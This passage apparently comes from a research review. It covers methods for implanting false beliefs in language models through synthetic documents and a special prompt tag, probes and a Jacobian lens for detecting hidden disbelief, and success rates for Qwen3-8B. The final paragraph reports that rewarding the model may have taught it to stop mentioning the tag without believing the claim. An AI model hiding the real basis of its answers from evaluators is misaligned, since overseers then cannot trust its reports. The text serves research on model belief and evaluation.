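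Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes worked on most of the falsehoods, but not on the most plausible ones, such as invented events dated after the model's training data ended. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

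Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in the tag, and tested it on new claims. They counted a reply as a success if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model still abandoned claims when challenged more often than models trained on a single claim.

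One test for hidden disbelief used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation is pushing the model towards. Words like "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting the claim. But the lens translates activations into words the model might say, so it could miss disbelief that the model has no tendency to put into words.

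The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the claim without citing the tag, in its reasoning as well as its answer. This raised its scores on several tests of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made those scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more deeply.
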